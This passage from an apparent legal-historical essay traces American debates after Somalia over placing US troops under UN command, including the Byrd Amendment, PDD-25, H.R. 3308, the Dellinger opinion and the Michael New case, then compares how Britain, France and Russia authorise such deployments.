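The UN was only partly responsible for drawing the United States into the manhunt. Howe lobbied hard for the task force, which was serving a Security Council resolution. But according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American agencies drafted the March resolution that gave UNOSOM II its mandate, and officials in Washington helped to draft the June one in about a day. The US government could also have kept refusing Howe, as it had for two months.

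American decisions also account for most of what went wrong on the day. In September Montgomery had asked for tanks, armoured infantry vehicles and artillery. Hoar and Powell supported sending the armour, but Aspin refused because he expected trouble from Congress. Hoar and Montgomery later testified that American armour would have reached the Rangers faster. They thought the Rangers' losses would probably have been the same, though the relief force might have had none. Garrison also doubted that tanks would have made much difference to his own men.

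The policy was also confused. Officials said publicly in late September that the United States had moved away from trying to capture Aideed, but nobody sent new instructions to the commanders in Mogadishu, who launched the raid six days later. Hooker, an American colonel writing at the National War College, blames vague objectives, flawed command relationships, secrecy, organisational rivalry and hubris.

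The UN's main weakness was that Bir could not make national contingents follow orders. An American assessment team that visited in July thought this was the biggest problem in Mogadishu. The French had left the city in June on instructions from Paris, and the Pakistanis and Moroccans would not continue offensive operations after heavy fighting that month. Montgomery wanted special operations troops partly because the allies would not act. Their refusal made it more likely that Americans would hunt Aideed alone.

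Dividing the command may also have slowed the rescue, because Montgomery had to collect vehicles from two other armies during the battle. If so, the delay resulted from the United States' own decision to keep its combat troops outside UN command.

### Congress sets an end date

On 7 October Clinton announced reinforcements, all under American command, and promised that nearly all US troops would leave Somalia by 31 March 1994. Many members of Congress wanted them out sooner. A resolution before a House committee would have directed the President to remove them by 31 January, using a procedure in the War Powers Resolution of 1973 that does not need the President's signature. The committee record in the U.S. House archives includes a warning that courts would very probably find this procedure unconstitutional because of the Supreme Court's 1983 decision against such legislative vetoes in *Chadha*.

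The U.S. Congress instead used its control of money. The Byrd Amendment, section 8151 of a defence spending act that became law on 11 November 1993, allowed spending on military operations in Somalia only until 31 March 1994. The limit applied to funds from "this or any other Act", so the Defense Department could not draw on another account. The President could ask for more time, but Congress would have to authorise it. The only exceptions were a small force to protect American diplomats and citizens, and some non-combat advisers to the UN commander.

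Clinton had already set the date himself, so the amendment mainly turned his promise into a legal limit. It also narrowed the mission to protecting Americans and their bases and helping keep relief supplies moving. Congress did not approve the hunt for Aideed, and complained in its findings that the UN had "diverted" the operation into one.

The act also required American officers to command all American combat forces in Somalia, under the ultimate authority of the President. This left the logistics troops under Bir. For the combat troops, it wrote into law more or less what Clinton had already ordered.

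Clinton objected all the same. In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1994* (1993), he read the provision as leaving him free to place combat troops under a foreign commander's temporary tactical control if their safety depended on it, while they remained under American operational command. The October rescue, in which American infantry rode in Malaysian vehicles, suggests why he might have wanted this narrow exception. But he based it on his constitutional authority as commander-in-chief, and that argument would apply equally to a stricter law.

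Nobody had to settle the point. American troops finished leaving Somalia by 25 March 1994, according to the GAO, though about 70 military personnel remained in April.

Congress was much more cautious about future missions. Elsewhere in the same act, it recommended that the President consult its leaders, where possible, at least 15 days before sending troops on a peacekeeping operation, and in any case no later than 48 hours afterwards. It also wanted him to consult before placing combat forces under a foreign commander's operational control, and to report within 48 hours of doing so. NATO and other existing arrangements were exempt. These recommendations expressed only the "sense of Congress" and were not binding. In its findings, Congress accepted that Americans had often fought under foreign commanders, but judged that the UN did not yet have the expertise to manage peace enforcement.

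A second defence act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-160* (1993), became law on 30 November. It stated Congress' belief that the President should seek authorisation for the Somalia deployment to continue by 15 November, a date that had already passed. The act also required a report on peacekeeping policy by 1 April 1994, covering the principles for placing troops under foreign command, the need for congressional approval, and proposals for Article 43 agreements.

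### What the directive of May 1994 required

Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25 on 3 May 1994. The administration kept the directive secret but released a detailed summary, the White House's *Clinton Administration Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1994). The summary sets out three levels of scrutiny, each stricter than the last.

Before voting for a new UN operation, officials were to consider whether:

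- the mission would advance American interests, and other countries shared an interest in acting together;
- there was a threat to peace, such as aggression, a humanitarian disaster with violence, or the violent overthrow of a democracy;
- the objectives were clear, including whether the mission was peacekeeping or enforcement;
- a peacekeeping mission had a ceasefire and the parties' consent, or an enforcement mission faced a significant threat;
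- the troops, money and mandate matched the task;
- the consequences of doing nothing were unacceptable;
- the expected length of the mission depended on clear objectives and realistic criteria for ending it.

Before recommending that Americans take part, officials also had to weigh the risks to them and consider whether the people and money were available and whether the mission needed the United States to succeed. The American role had to have an identifiable end point and acceptable command arrangements. Officials had to have domestic and congressional support or be able to marshal it.

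The strictest level applied when the United States would play a significant part in an enforcement mission likely to involve combat. Officials then had to look for a determination to commit enough forces, a plan to achieve the objectives decisively, and a commitment to adjust the size and makeup of the force as necessary.

Somalia's influence on this last set of questions is easy to see. Aspin had sent the Rangers and then refused to send armour. Admiral David Jeremiah, Powell's deputy, had repeatedly asked at meetings what the United States was ultimately trying to achieve there. If officials had taken these questions seriously in August 1993, they would have struggled to recommend the deployment.

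But a president could still send troops into a mission that failed several of these factors. The White House described the voting factors as an aid to decision-making, and at every level officials were to judge their cumulative weight, with no single factor necessarily decisive. The factor about congressional support also called for a political judgment and did not require a vote, let alone the kind of prior consent that the German court was about to demand.

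### Command under the directive

According to the directive's summary, the President "retains and will never relinquish command authority" over American forces but may place them under a UN commander's operational control case by case. The larger the American role, the less likely this would be. Large American forces in a major enforcement mission likely to involve combat should "ordinarily" operate under American command, or through NATO or a coalition.

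American officers serving under a UN commander could report separately to their American superiors as well as to the UN. If they received an order that was illegal under American or international law, or outside the agreed mandate, and could not resolve the matter with the UN commander, they would refer it to their American superiors. The United States could also end its participation at any time and take whatever action it thought necessary to protect troops in danger.

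The procedure for referring orders is narrow. It covers orders that are illegal or outside the mandate, but not those an American officer considers unwise. The right to protect endangered troops is much broader. Soldiers in combat are nearly always in danger, so a government could use this right to override a UN commander when he most needed to be obeyed. The White House denied any intention of subverting the operational chain of command. But the UN's current policy forbids contingents to act on national instructions, and an American unit with its own line of communication to Washington probably could not always comply.

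The directive also ruled out American support for a standing UN army and the earmarking of particular US units for UN missions. The United States would only tell the UN what capabilities it had, without committing to provide them. Congress had asked about Article 43 agreements a few months earlier, and this policy almost ruled out such an agreement.

### Policy that a later president could change

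Presidential Decision Directive 25 was an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and Congress never voted on it. It did not change the President's existing power over troops, and he or any successor could revise or drop it without anyone's approval. President Obama issued new guidance on UN peace operations in 2015. Clinton could not have repealed the Byrd Amendment on his own, although it was much shorter and covered only one country for a few months.

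Clinton also could not carry out the directive's funding plans by himself. He wanted to cut the American share of UN peacekeeping costs from 31.7% to 25% by 1 January 1996, and to warn the UN that Congress would probably refuse to pay more than 25% after the 1995 financial year. The directive could make the cut a goal for American diplomats, but it could not change what the UN charged. Clinton also wanted the Defense Department to take over the UN bills for enforcement missions and for any peacekeeping mission with American combat units. This required new legislation to create the account.

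The White House promised Congress more consultation, including monthly staff briefings, early notice of unexpected Security Council votes, and information about command arrangements whenever American units joined a UN operation. At the same time, it supported a bill that would have removed the War Powers Resolution's 60-day withdrawal rule, one of Congress's few statutory means of ending deployments.

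### The sovereignty objection

Schlafly, a conservative activist, called the directive "the most unconstitutional transfer of power in the history of America". She argued that Americans enlist expecting to take orders from other Americans, under American law and for American purposes. She thought the distinction between command and operational control was a trick of language, because the President would keep the title of commander-in-chief while a foreigner who answered to the Security Council told the troops what to do. She thought Congress should decide whether service in a UN mission was in the national interest. She also objected that the order was secret and that Defense Department money would go to the UN.

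The administration replied that there was "nothing new" in its policy. Americans had served under foreign operational control since the Revolutionary War, including in both world wars, NATO and the Gulf in 1991, and had taken part in UN operations since 1948. It held that the chain of command from the President to the lowest American commander in the field remained intact.

Schlafly overstated some of her case. She took the summary to mean that the "cumulative effect" of civil wars and ethnic conflicts obliged the United States to intervene. The summary says only that the effect is significant, and adds that the administration was not seeking more UN operations or a larger American role in them. The distinction she mocked also does limit a UN commander's authority. But she was right that it would be little comfort to a soldier under fire, who has to follow tactical orders regardless of who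 holds full command.

The administration's precedents answered her point about foreign commanders better than her point about the UN. The infantry deployment in Macedonia was new, although the troops were there to monitor a border and not to fight.

Precedents about command, such as Foch's in 1918, also could not answer her point about congressional consent. Withdrawing the directive would not have helped her much either, because Clinton claimed that the Constitution gave him the power to lend troops, and he had used it in Somalia a year earlier. Taking that power away required a statute, and in 1995 the new Republican majority in the House passed a bill to restrict UN command.

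## 1995 onwards: Congress tries to forbid UN command and the executive resists

House Republicans began trying to restrict UN command before they won their majority. Floyd Spence of South Carolina and Benjamin Gilman of New York proposed limits in 1993 and 1994, and the Democrats voted both down, as Gilman recalled in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1996). Republicans then put the idea into the Contract with America, their programme for the 1994 election, and in 1995 they included it in H.R. 7, the National Security Revitalization Act. The House passed the bill, but the Senate sent it to a committee that never reported it out, according to the Congressional Research Service.

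Later that year both houses of Congress passed H.R. 1530, the bill authorising defence programmes for 1996, with a version of the restriction attached. Clinton vetoed the bill, partly on the ground that the restriction infringed his authority as commander-in-chief. Congress removed the restriction, and he signed the revised bill.

In April 1996 James Longley, a Maine Republican, reintroduced the restriction as a separate bill, H.R. 3308. Longley was a Marine reserve officer who had served in the 1991 Gulf War. He said he had broken with his party's leaders at least three times when he thought they were interfering with the President's authority, and he did not think this bill did so.

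### What H.R. 3308 would have done

The bill would have barred the Defense Department from funding the activities of any American unit under UN operational or tactical control. A unit counted as under UN control only if it met two conditions. The person directing it had to be acting for the UN in an operation that the Security Council had authorised, and the senior military commander of the whole force had to be a foreigner or an American who was not an active-duty officer. An American battalion could therefore have served under a Pakistani brigade commander if an American general led the mission's troops.

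NATO operations were exempt, as were the existing missions in Macedonia and Croatia and any placement that Congress had specifically authorised by law.

The President could also waive the ban. At least 15 days before the UN took control, he had to certify to Congress that the arrangement was in the national security interests of the United States. In an emergency he could send the certificate up to 48 hours after control had passed. With it he had to send a report covering eleven items:

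1. the national security interests at stake;
2. the mission of the American forces;
3. their expected size and composition;
4. their precise command relationship with the UN;
5. their precise command relationship with the American regional commander;
6. how far they would rely on other countries' troops for protection, and whether those troops were up to it;
7. the exit strategy;
8. how far American commanders could report separately to their own superiors and decline orders that were illegal or outside the mandate;
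9. how far the United States could withdraw its forces or act to protect them;
10. how far they would have to wear UN insignia;
11. the expected extra cost per month.

Items 8 and 9 closely follow Clinton's 1994 peacekeeping directive. But the bill only required the President to describe the extent of these safeguards. He could have reported that American commanders had no right to decline an order and gone ahead anyway. The bill set no standard for the report to meet and gave Congress no vote on it. It was therefore closer to a reporting requirement, enforced by the loss of funds, than to the ban that both its supporters and opponents described.

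### The House debates the bill

Supporters talked mostly about Somalia. Randy Cunningham of California said that 18 Rangers had died there "under U.N. control". That was wrong, as Robert Dornan, another supporter from California, made fairly clear when he told the House that General Montgomery had said the Rangers were not even under his command. H.R. 3308 would have applied to the American supply troops under General Bir, but not to the Rangers' raid.

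Harold Rogers of Kentucky, who chaired the subcommittee that funded American contributions to the UN, had better evidence. He had found that about 40 people at headquarters were at one time trying to manage 18 operations. They worked office hours, he said, and nobody answered the phone when a force got into trouble at night or over a weekend. Rogers conceded that this had improved somewhat. Spence quoted the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who had admitted in 1995 that the UN could not command peace enforcement operations and that it would be "folly" to try. These are good reasons for not putting combat troops under UN command, but weaker ones for restricting a truce observation mission, which the bill treated the same way.

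The bill's opponents exaggerated too. Patricia Schroeder of Colorado repeated a claim that President Bush could not have assembled the Gulf coalition if the bill had been law. David Skaggs, another Colorado Democrat, said the bill threatened an arrangement that placed an American division in Korea under a South Korean general. Active-duty American generals led the forces in both cases, so neither case would have met the bill's definition.

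Ronald Dellums of California was a more awkward opponent for the bill's supporters because he had a record of defending Congress's war powers against presidents. He had voted against the War Powers Resolution because it let presidents use force before asking Congress, and he had sued President Bush to defend Congress's power to declare war. But he thought the Constitution let the President decide who should direct the troops once the country had decided to send them. He also complained that the committee had held no hearings devoted to the bill and had heard no constitutional experts. Gerald Solomon of New York, who managed the bill's path to the floor, replied that the House had already considered the same idea four times.

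Skaggs also made a tactical argument that if Congress wanted presidents to respect its power over war, it should respect their power over command. In constitutional law, one does not depend on the other. Restraint by Congress probably would not have gained it much either, because presidents since Truman had conceded so little on war powers.

Helen Chenoweth, an Idaho Republican, opposed the bill because she thought it let the President put American soldiers under a foreign UN commander by signing a certificate, whereas the UN Participation Act of 1945 required a vote in Congress. Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland had been the only member to vote against the bill in committee, partly for the same reason. The bill already stated that it gave the President no authority to use troops or to place them under foreign command. Spence offered an amendment adding that nothing in the bill affected section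 6 of the 1945 Act, and the House adopted it without opposition.

Chenoweth read the amendment as requiring the President to get authorisation from Congress whenever he put soldiers in danger under UN control. Section 6 is narrower, because it covers only Article 43 agreements. The amendment therefore kept the existing law without settling the disagreement about what it meant.

H.R. 3308 never became law, and the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had passed no restriction of this kind by November 2001.

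### The Justice Department's case against the bill

The National Security Council's legal adviser had asked the Office of Legal Counsel about the bill that spring. Walter Dellinger, who headed the office, replied on 8 May 1996 that the bill was unconstitutional. The copy of his opinion that Skaggs put into the Congressional Record ends by strongly recommending a veto, but that line is not in the version published later.

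Dellinger started from the clause that makes the President commander-in-chief. He wrote that there was "no room to doubt" that it lets the President alone choose who exercises operational and tactical control over American forces. He relied on an 1850 Supreme Court statement that the President may direct the forces and employ them as he thinks most effective, and similar remarks by Alexander Hamilton, William Howard Taft and Robert Jackson.

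Dellinger accepted that Congress could make general rules for the military establishment, but argued that those rules could not "unduly constrain" the President's choice of particular people for particular commands. He cited the acting Attorney General, Rankin, who advised President Eisenhower in 1956 that he could appoint a certain officer as a temporary brigadier general in the Marines even though a statutory selection board had not recommended the man. Dellinger reasoned that if Congress could not stop the President from promoting that officer, it could not stop him from choosing a UN general.

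Dellinger addressed a difficulty with this comparison in a footnote. The 1956 advice rested chiefly on the Appointments Clause, which governs appointment to federal office. A foreign general who directs American troops at the President's request performs military functions but holds no federal office, so the clause does not apply to him. Dellinger thought the reasoning also applied to the commander-in-chief power anyway.

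His second argument was diplomatic. Peacekeeping missions depend on bargains among the countries that supply troops and the country that receives them, and the commander's nationality can decide whether a mission works. He argued that Congress could not restrict the President in negotiating those arrangements, at least for operations in which the United States could "otherwise lawfully participate".

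In his view, the waiver did not save the bill, because Congress may not attach conditions to a power that the Constitution gives to the President outright. Acting through spending did not save it either, because although Congress can refuse to fund something, it cannot use funding to reach a result that it has no power to order directly. The Supreme Court had applied this principle in 1872 to an appropriations act that interfered with the President's power to pardon.

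### How well the opinion holds up

The two arguments about waivers and money depend on the first one. If the President alone has the power to choose the commander, Congress probably cannot require a certificate for his choice or withhold funds because of it. If Congress shares that power, a waiver with a reporting duty is a mild use of it.

Dellinger treated Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces as little more than authority over the "framework" of the military. Gilman thought the power went much further. He argued that because Congress already required the Senate to confirm senior American officers before they took command, it could demand the same of foreign commanders, or forbid foreign operational control altogether. Howard McKeon of California told the House that the Congressional Research Service had found the bill consistent with Congress's powers. Dellinger's footnote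 partly answers Gilman's point about confirmation, since a foreign general is not an American officer, but it oddly implies that Congress may have no say about a foreign general even though the Senate may examine an American one.

Dellinger's authorities support his position less than they appear to. The 1850 statement concerns forces "placed by law at his command", which leaves open what the law may provide when it places them there. Taft and George Sutherland, whom he also quoted, were writing about battle plans and the movement of armies in the field, whereas H.R. 3308 would have applied before a mission began, or within two days in an emergency. Rankin had told Eisenhower that Congress could "point out the general class of individuals" from whom a president might choose, and a rule that American officers should lead the UN forces in which Americans serve describes such a class.

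The opinion does not discuss the UN Participation Act, which is a greater difficulty for its argument. If the President alone may choose the commander, it is hard to see how section 7 of the Act could cap the number of soldiers he lends to the UN or keep them out of combat. Section 7, which dates from 1949, is also stricter than the 1996 limits because it has no waiver.

Dellinger could have answered in two ways. First, he might have said that sections 6 and 7 determine whether American troops join a UN mission, and that the President decides who directs them once they have joined. This would have been consistent with his diplomatic argument, which he had limited to operations in which the country could lawfully take part. But joining a UN mission usually means accepting the UN's force commander, so a law against lending an infantry brigade would keep it from serving under a foreign general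 just as effectively as a law against foreign command.

He might also have argued that section 7 only grants permission, but on his theory the President never needed it. That contradicts what the State Department told Congress in 1949, and it would mean that Congress wrote careful limits into a law whose only effect was to settle allowances.

The opinion is convincing against a statute that replaced a commander in the middle of a battle or dictated the President's choice of general, but much less so against a general rule made in advance, and it is weakest on the waiver. Spence pointed out that the defence act for 1994 already required a formal report whenever a president placed American forces under a foreign officer in a UN operation. H.R. 3308 would have added a certificate and a deadline, and made funding conditional on both. Skaggs called this unworkable because it required a president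 to foresee the unforeseeable, but most of the required items were plans and estimates that any competent staff would have prepared before sending troops abroad.

Because the bill failed, no court ruled on it. The courts did consider UN command in the case of a soldier who thought the President had no power to place him under it.

### Michael New refuses the blue beret

Specialist Michael New was an Army medic in the 1st Battalion, 15th Infantry. In the summer of 1995 he learned that his unit would join the UN Preventive Deployment Force in Macedonia that November, and that he would have to add a UN shoulder patch and a blue UN cap to his American uniform. He had served in Kuwait without having to wear UN insignia. He thought wearing them would show a shift of allegiance to the UN that he had never agreed to.

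*United States v. Michael G. New* (2001), decided by the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, sets out the facts. In August New's superiors told him to research the UN's history and objectives. At their suggestion he also wrote a statement of his position, saying he could not judge whether the order was lawful because he did not understand its legal basis. His father raised the matter on the internet, the press covered it, and New used his leave to meet members of Congress in Washington. He handed in two uniforms for alteration as ordered, but on 10 October he came to formation in an unaltered one. His superiors removed him, and two hours later the battalion commander gave him a second chance, which he refused.

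A court-martial convicted him in January 1996 of disobeying a lawful order and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. According to the Congressional Research Service, his was the first challenge to the President's constitutional authority to place American troops under foreign commanders.

New's lawyers argued that the order broke the Army's uniform regulation and the clause of the Constitution that forbids officials to accept gifts or titles from foreign states without Congress's consent. They also challenged the deployment, which the President had treated as non-combatant service under section 7 of the UN Participation Act. As summarised in the D.C. Circuit's *United States ex rel. Michael G. New v. Donald H. Rumsfeld* (2006), they argued that it was a combat operation, which needed Congress's approval under section 6, and that UN operational control violated the commander-in-chief clause,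 the Appointments Clause and the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude.

New and the Justice Department drew opposite conclusions from the same clause within a few months of each other. Dellinger held that the President's supreme command includes the right to choose a UN general, while New believed that a president who does so gives away a command the Constitution requires him to keep.

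The trial judge ruled that the order was lawful and that the legality of the deployment was a political question, one the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. As a result, according to the 1999 decision of the Army's appeals court, also called *United States v. New*, New could not give the court-martial panel, the military equivalent of a jury, evidence against Clinton's legal justification for the mission. He could argue only that he had made a mistake, had been unable to comply, or had been obeying higher orders.

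His appeals went through the military courts and the civilian courts in turn.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Federal district court, Washington | Dismisses New's petition because the military courts have not finished |
| November 1997 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the dismissal |
| April 1999 | Army Court of Criminal Appeals | Upholds the conviction |
| June 2001 | Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces | Upholds the conviction |
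| October 2001 | Supreme Court | Declines to hear the case |
| 2004 | Federal district court, Washington | Dismisses a renewed challenge |
| May 2006 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the dismissal |

### Why he lost

New had little basis for challenging the uniform order. Army rules let commanders prescribe what soldiers wear in a manoeuvre area and add items for safety, and the trial judge found that easily identified soldiers are safer where fighting might break out. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, and New offered no evidence that this one had nothing to do with safety. The D.C. Circuit called his claim that the patch and cap were gifts from a foreign government "a stretch at best". The trial judge had held that they were not, and added that Congress seemed to have authorised soldiers to accept them through the UN Participation Act.

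In his reasoning about safety, the judge described "combat-equipped soldiers performing tactical operations" in a potential combat environment, but the President's authority under section 7 depended on the soldiers serving in a non-combatant capacity. The two can be reconciled, because section 7 allows observers and guards, and a guard may need to be armed and easy to recognise. Still, it was reasonable to question whether an infantry battalion on a tense border fitted that description.

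Even if it didn't, New would still have had to persuade a court that sections 6 and 7 together provide the only ways a president may lend troops to the UN. That argument is close to Louis Fisher's about Korea, and has the same weak support in the text.

No court ruled on that point. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held that the lawfulness of an order was a question of law for the judge, so that different panels could not reach conflicting verdicts on the same order. It also agreed that the deployment was a political question, noting that courts had consistently refused to review a president's use of the armed forces abroad, as recently as the Gulf crisis of 1990.

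Judge Effron joined the majority but wrote separately about what would happen if soldiers could put such questions to a court-martial. He observed that during the Korean War, an undeclared and bitterly disputed conflict, soldiers could have disobeyed orders and asked military judges to settle the argument between Congress and the President. New could object without disobeying orders by complaining to his superiors, an inspector general or members of Congress, and he had complained to members of Congress.

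Effron also limited the ruling, saying that judges may not call an issue a political question to avoid deciding whether an order required a crime or violated a soldier's own rights. If an American soldier refused a UN commander's order to shoot prisoners, the court would have to decide whether the order was lawful.

When New's case returned to the civilian courts, he had to show a fundamental defect in his court-martial. Civilian judges generally accept a court-martial's judgment if the military courts gave the soldier's claims fair consideration. In *U.S. ex rel. New v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the district court found that some of his claims were beyond its power to review or raised political questions, and that the rest had no merit. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2006 that the military courts' use of the political question doctrine deserved deference.

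### What the courts left undecided

New lost every time in more than ten years of litigation, but no court decided whether the Macedonia mission complied with the UN Participation Act, or whether the Constitution allows a president to put soldiers under UN operational control. His losses therefore do not show that the executive branch's view of the law is correct.

The D.C. Circuit noted that courts had previously decided Appointments Clause and Thirteenth Amendment cases without treating them as political questions. It left open how the political question doctrine would apply in an "otherwise properly framed civil suit" and held only that military discipline called for a broader version of the doctrine. It did not decide whether New had standing, the legal right to raise these objections.

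A different plaintiff might get further, though it is not obvious who that would be. A soldier who obeyed orders and then sued would avoid the problem of discipline, but a soldier who tried this before the Gulf War, in *Ange v. Bush*, also failed to get a ruling. In practice, the limits in section 7 bind a president only as far as Congress is willing to enforce them.

In response to New's case, Bartlett and James Traficant of Ohio proposed an amendment during the debate on H.R. 3308. It said that no member of the armed forces should have to wear UN insignia unless a law specifically authorised it for that operation. Bartlett said the amendment would not affect New's conviction. Dellums, a former Marine, answered that wearing a patch was not taking an oath and that nobody was asking soldiers to pledge allegiance to the UN. The Congressional Research Service confirms that Americans in multinational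 forces swear no oath to any other power or organisation and that they keep their national uniforms. Neither the bill nor the amendment became law.

### Fewer Americans under the UN

While Congress and the White House argued about UN command, the number of Americans under it shrank. On 31 August 2001 the United States had 43 troops in seven UN operations. That November it had about 6,500 under a French general in NATO's force in Kosovo and 865 under a Canadian commander in a non-UN force in the Sinai. Those deployments caused far less protest, which suggests that many critics objected more to the UN than to foreign generals. Some critics wanted to go much further than H.R. 3308. A bill that Representative Ron Paul introduced in 2001 would have withdrawn the United States from the UN and cut off money for any American service in its peacekeeping operations.

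The government could also protect its troops without a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials had a virtual veto over the choice of top commanders for UN operations that included American troops. This veto addressed part of the worry about incompetent foreign officers, but only if officials were willing to use it.

President Obama's *Memorandum on United States Support to United Nations Peace Operations* (2015) revised the policy but kept Clinton's 1994 directive in effect wherever the two did not conflict. The memorandum repeats Clinton's position on command and operational control, again citing the practice of earlier presidents, and does not call for a vote in Congress.

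Obama's memorandum had different practical aims from the 1994 policy. In 1994 officials had been deciding when American units should join UN missions. By 2015 the UN had 16 peacekeeping missions with more than 100,000 soldiers and police, and none of their military units were American. Obama did not propose to change that on any large scale. The United States paid more towards peacekeeping than any other country, and trained and equipped more of the troops. The memorandum concentrates on improving this support, supplying technology and pressing the UN to reform.

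Under it, the government would "strongly consider" sending American personnel if they had skills in which the United States specialised, if they could substantially improve the mission, and if their absence would not harm American operations elsewhere. Departments were to identify important posts in UN missions and fill them faster, and the Defense Department was to develop a group of officers able to serve in senior UN positions. Lending a few officers to a headquarters staff is the kind of arrangement Congress had in mind in 1949, and it fits within section 7 much more easily than sending infantry to Macedonia did.

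## 1995–2020: Britain, France, Russia, China and South Korea

No British statute limits how many soldiers the government may lend to the UN or what they may do there, so the American argument over sections 6 and 7 could not arise in Britain. A prime minister can put an infantry battalion under a UN general without a vote in Parliament. France, Russia and China also leave most of the decision to the executive, though Russia requires its upper house to consent before a unit goes. These four countries and the United States are the permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto a mission before the question of troops arises. South Korea has no veto, and its rule is the strictest of the five countries covered in this section.

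| State | Who must consent before a unit joins a UN mission | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The government | Royal prerogative |
| France | The government; parliament votes only if the operation passes four months | Constitution, Article 35 |
| Russia | The President and the Federation Council, the upper house | Constitution, Article 102; peacekeeping personnel law of 1995 |
| China | The government and the military leadership | National Defence Law; military peacekeeping regulations of 2012 |
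| South Korea | The National Assembly, in advance | Constitution, Article 60; UN peacekeeping act of 2010 |

### Britain: a convention about combat

The power to send British forces abroad is part of the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name without needing a statute. Full Fact's *Does parliament get a vote on military intervention?* quotes the House of Lords Constitution Committee's conclusion that Parliament has "no legal role" in approving deployments. The Ministry of Defence takes the same view in an answer to an MP, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, and adds that advance publicity could put troops at risk.

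Since 2003 a political convention has developed around this power. That year Tony Blair's government asked the House of Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq and won by 412 votes to 149. The House had debated the Kosovo campaign in 1999 without a substantive vote, and Wagner, Peters and Glahn (2010), in *Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004*, still treated the Iraq vote as an exception. The House later voted on military action in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2013, Iraq in 2014 and Syria again in 2015. The 2013 vote is the best evidence that the convention restrains governments. The Commons rejected strikes on Syria by 285 to 272, and David Cameron dropped the plan, although he could lawfully have proceeded.

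James Strong, a specialist in British foreign policy interviewed in *The War Powers Convention* (2018), called the convention "tentative" and described it as covering combat operations. Most UN peacekeeping therefore falls outside it. According to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, the government justified sending military assets to Mali in 2013 without a vote by arguing that the request was urgent, that British forces would not be in combat and that they were supporting a Security Council resolution. About 300 British soldiers joined the UN's own force in Mali in December 2020, also by ministerial decision.

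Attempts to turn the convention into a firmer rule have failed so far. According to a UK Parliament summary, a Commons committee found in 2019 that governments were clearly expected to seek approval beforehand wherever possible, but it wanted ministers to keep the power itself. The committee proposed a resolution setting out when MPs expected to be consulted, but it was not adopted. The Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war* argues that this was partly because a non-binding resolution would have changed nothing of substance.

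Richard Foord, a Liberal Democrat, tried legislation instead. His *Military Action Bill* (2025) would require approval for deployments to armed conflict, except in emergencies or to comply with treaty obligations. An Article 43 agreement would create a treaty obligation to supply troops, so MPs might have no vote under the bill when the Council called for those troops, depending on the final wording. Another private member's bill of the same session, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, would extend the requirement to military equipment and to other countries' use of British bases.

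Section 1 of Parliament's *United Nations Act 1946* lets ministers make the rules needed to carry out non-military measures when the Security Council calls on Britain to do so under Article 41. They make these rules by Order in Council, a form of executive legislation. The power corresponds to the sanctions power in section 5 of the American act, but the British Act has no counterpart to section 6. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down an order freezing the assets of terrorism suspects because the Act's general wording did not clearly authorise ministers to interfere so far with individual rights.

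### France: a vote after four months

Until 2008 French governments had much the same freedom. The constitution required parliament to authorise a declaration of war, but governments had stopped declaring wars and could decide for themselves whether to hold a vote on other military operations. Parliament was therefore a weak check, because a government could skip any vote it might lose. Wagner and colleagues recount that President Mitterrand asked for a vote before the Gulf War in January 1991, while Prime Minister Jospin refused one on Kosovo in April 1999 because his majority was divided.

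France's constitutional reform of July 2008 rewrote Article 35. Within three days of the start of an operation abroad, the government must tell parliament that it has sent forces and state the operation's objectives. Parliament may debate this but may not vote. If the operation lasts more than four months, the government must ask parliament to authorise its extension, and the government can ask the National Assembly to make the final decision if the Senate disagrees. If parliament is not sitting when the four months end, it decides at the start of its next session.

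According to the Assemblée nationale's *La déclaration de guerre et les interventions armées à l'étranger*, once parliament has authorised a military operation abroad, the French government has no duty to seek approval again, however long the operation lasts. The Assembly voted under this rule seven times between 2008 and 2017 and approved an extension each time. One of its votes in January 2009 extended the French deployment in Lebanon, where most of the soldiers were serving in the UN force, so the rule applies to troops under UN command.

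Because there is only one vote, it also matters when one operation ends and another begins. In August 2014 Operation Barkhane replaced France's operations in Mali and Chad. The government did not ask for a vote, and a deputy asked in a written question, published by the Assemblée nationale, whether this was constitutional. Parliament had authorised the extension of the earlier Mali operation in 2013. That vote covered Barkhane if it was the same intervention under a new name, but if it was a new intervention with a wider area, the four months should have started again. Article 35 does not define an intervention, so the government decides first whether an operation is a new one.

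A bill introduced in the current legislature and published by the Assemblée nationale calls the arrangement weakly binding, because parliament's consent comes only after four months. That seems fair, since French soldiers are already in the field by then, and a deputy who would have voted against sending them may well think that pulling them out is worse. Still, the government has to defend the operation in public at a fixed point, which no British government has to do.

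### Russia: a vote on paper

Under Article 102 of Russia's 1993 constitution, the Federation Council decides whether the armed forces may be used outside the country. A 1995 federal law applies this rule to peacekeeping. Its title, which Tuzmukhamedov gives in *Некоторые правовые проблемы операций по поддержанию мира*, refers to military and civilian personnel for "maintaining or restoring" international peace, so the law was meant to cover more than ceasefire monitoring. The law lets the President send individual soldiers, such as observers, on his own decision, but requires a Federation Council resolution to send units.

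Formally, a Russian president has less freedom than a British prime minister to lend a battalion to the UN, but in practice the Federation Council has not been much of an obstacle. On 30 September 2015 it unanimously approved the use of Russian forces in Syria, and the air strikes began the same day.

The Council has also consented in advance to some deployments. After the 2008 war with Georgia, parliament amended the federal law *Об обороне* (On Defence, 1996) to allow the "operational use" of forces abroad for four purposes: answering an attack on Russian troops stationed there, defending another state that asks for help, protecting Russian citizens from armed attack, and fighting piracy. In December 2009 the Council authorised the President to decide on such operations himself, including their size, area and length. UN peacekeeping is not among the four purposes, so the President still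 needs a new resolution to send a battalion to a UN mission.

### China: no vote required

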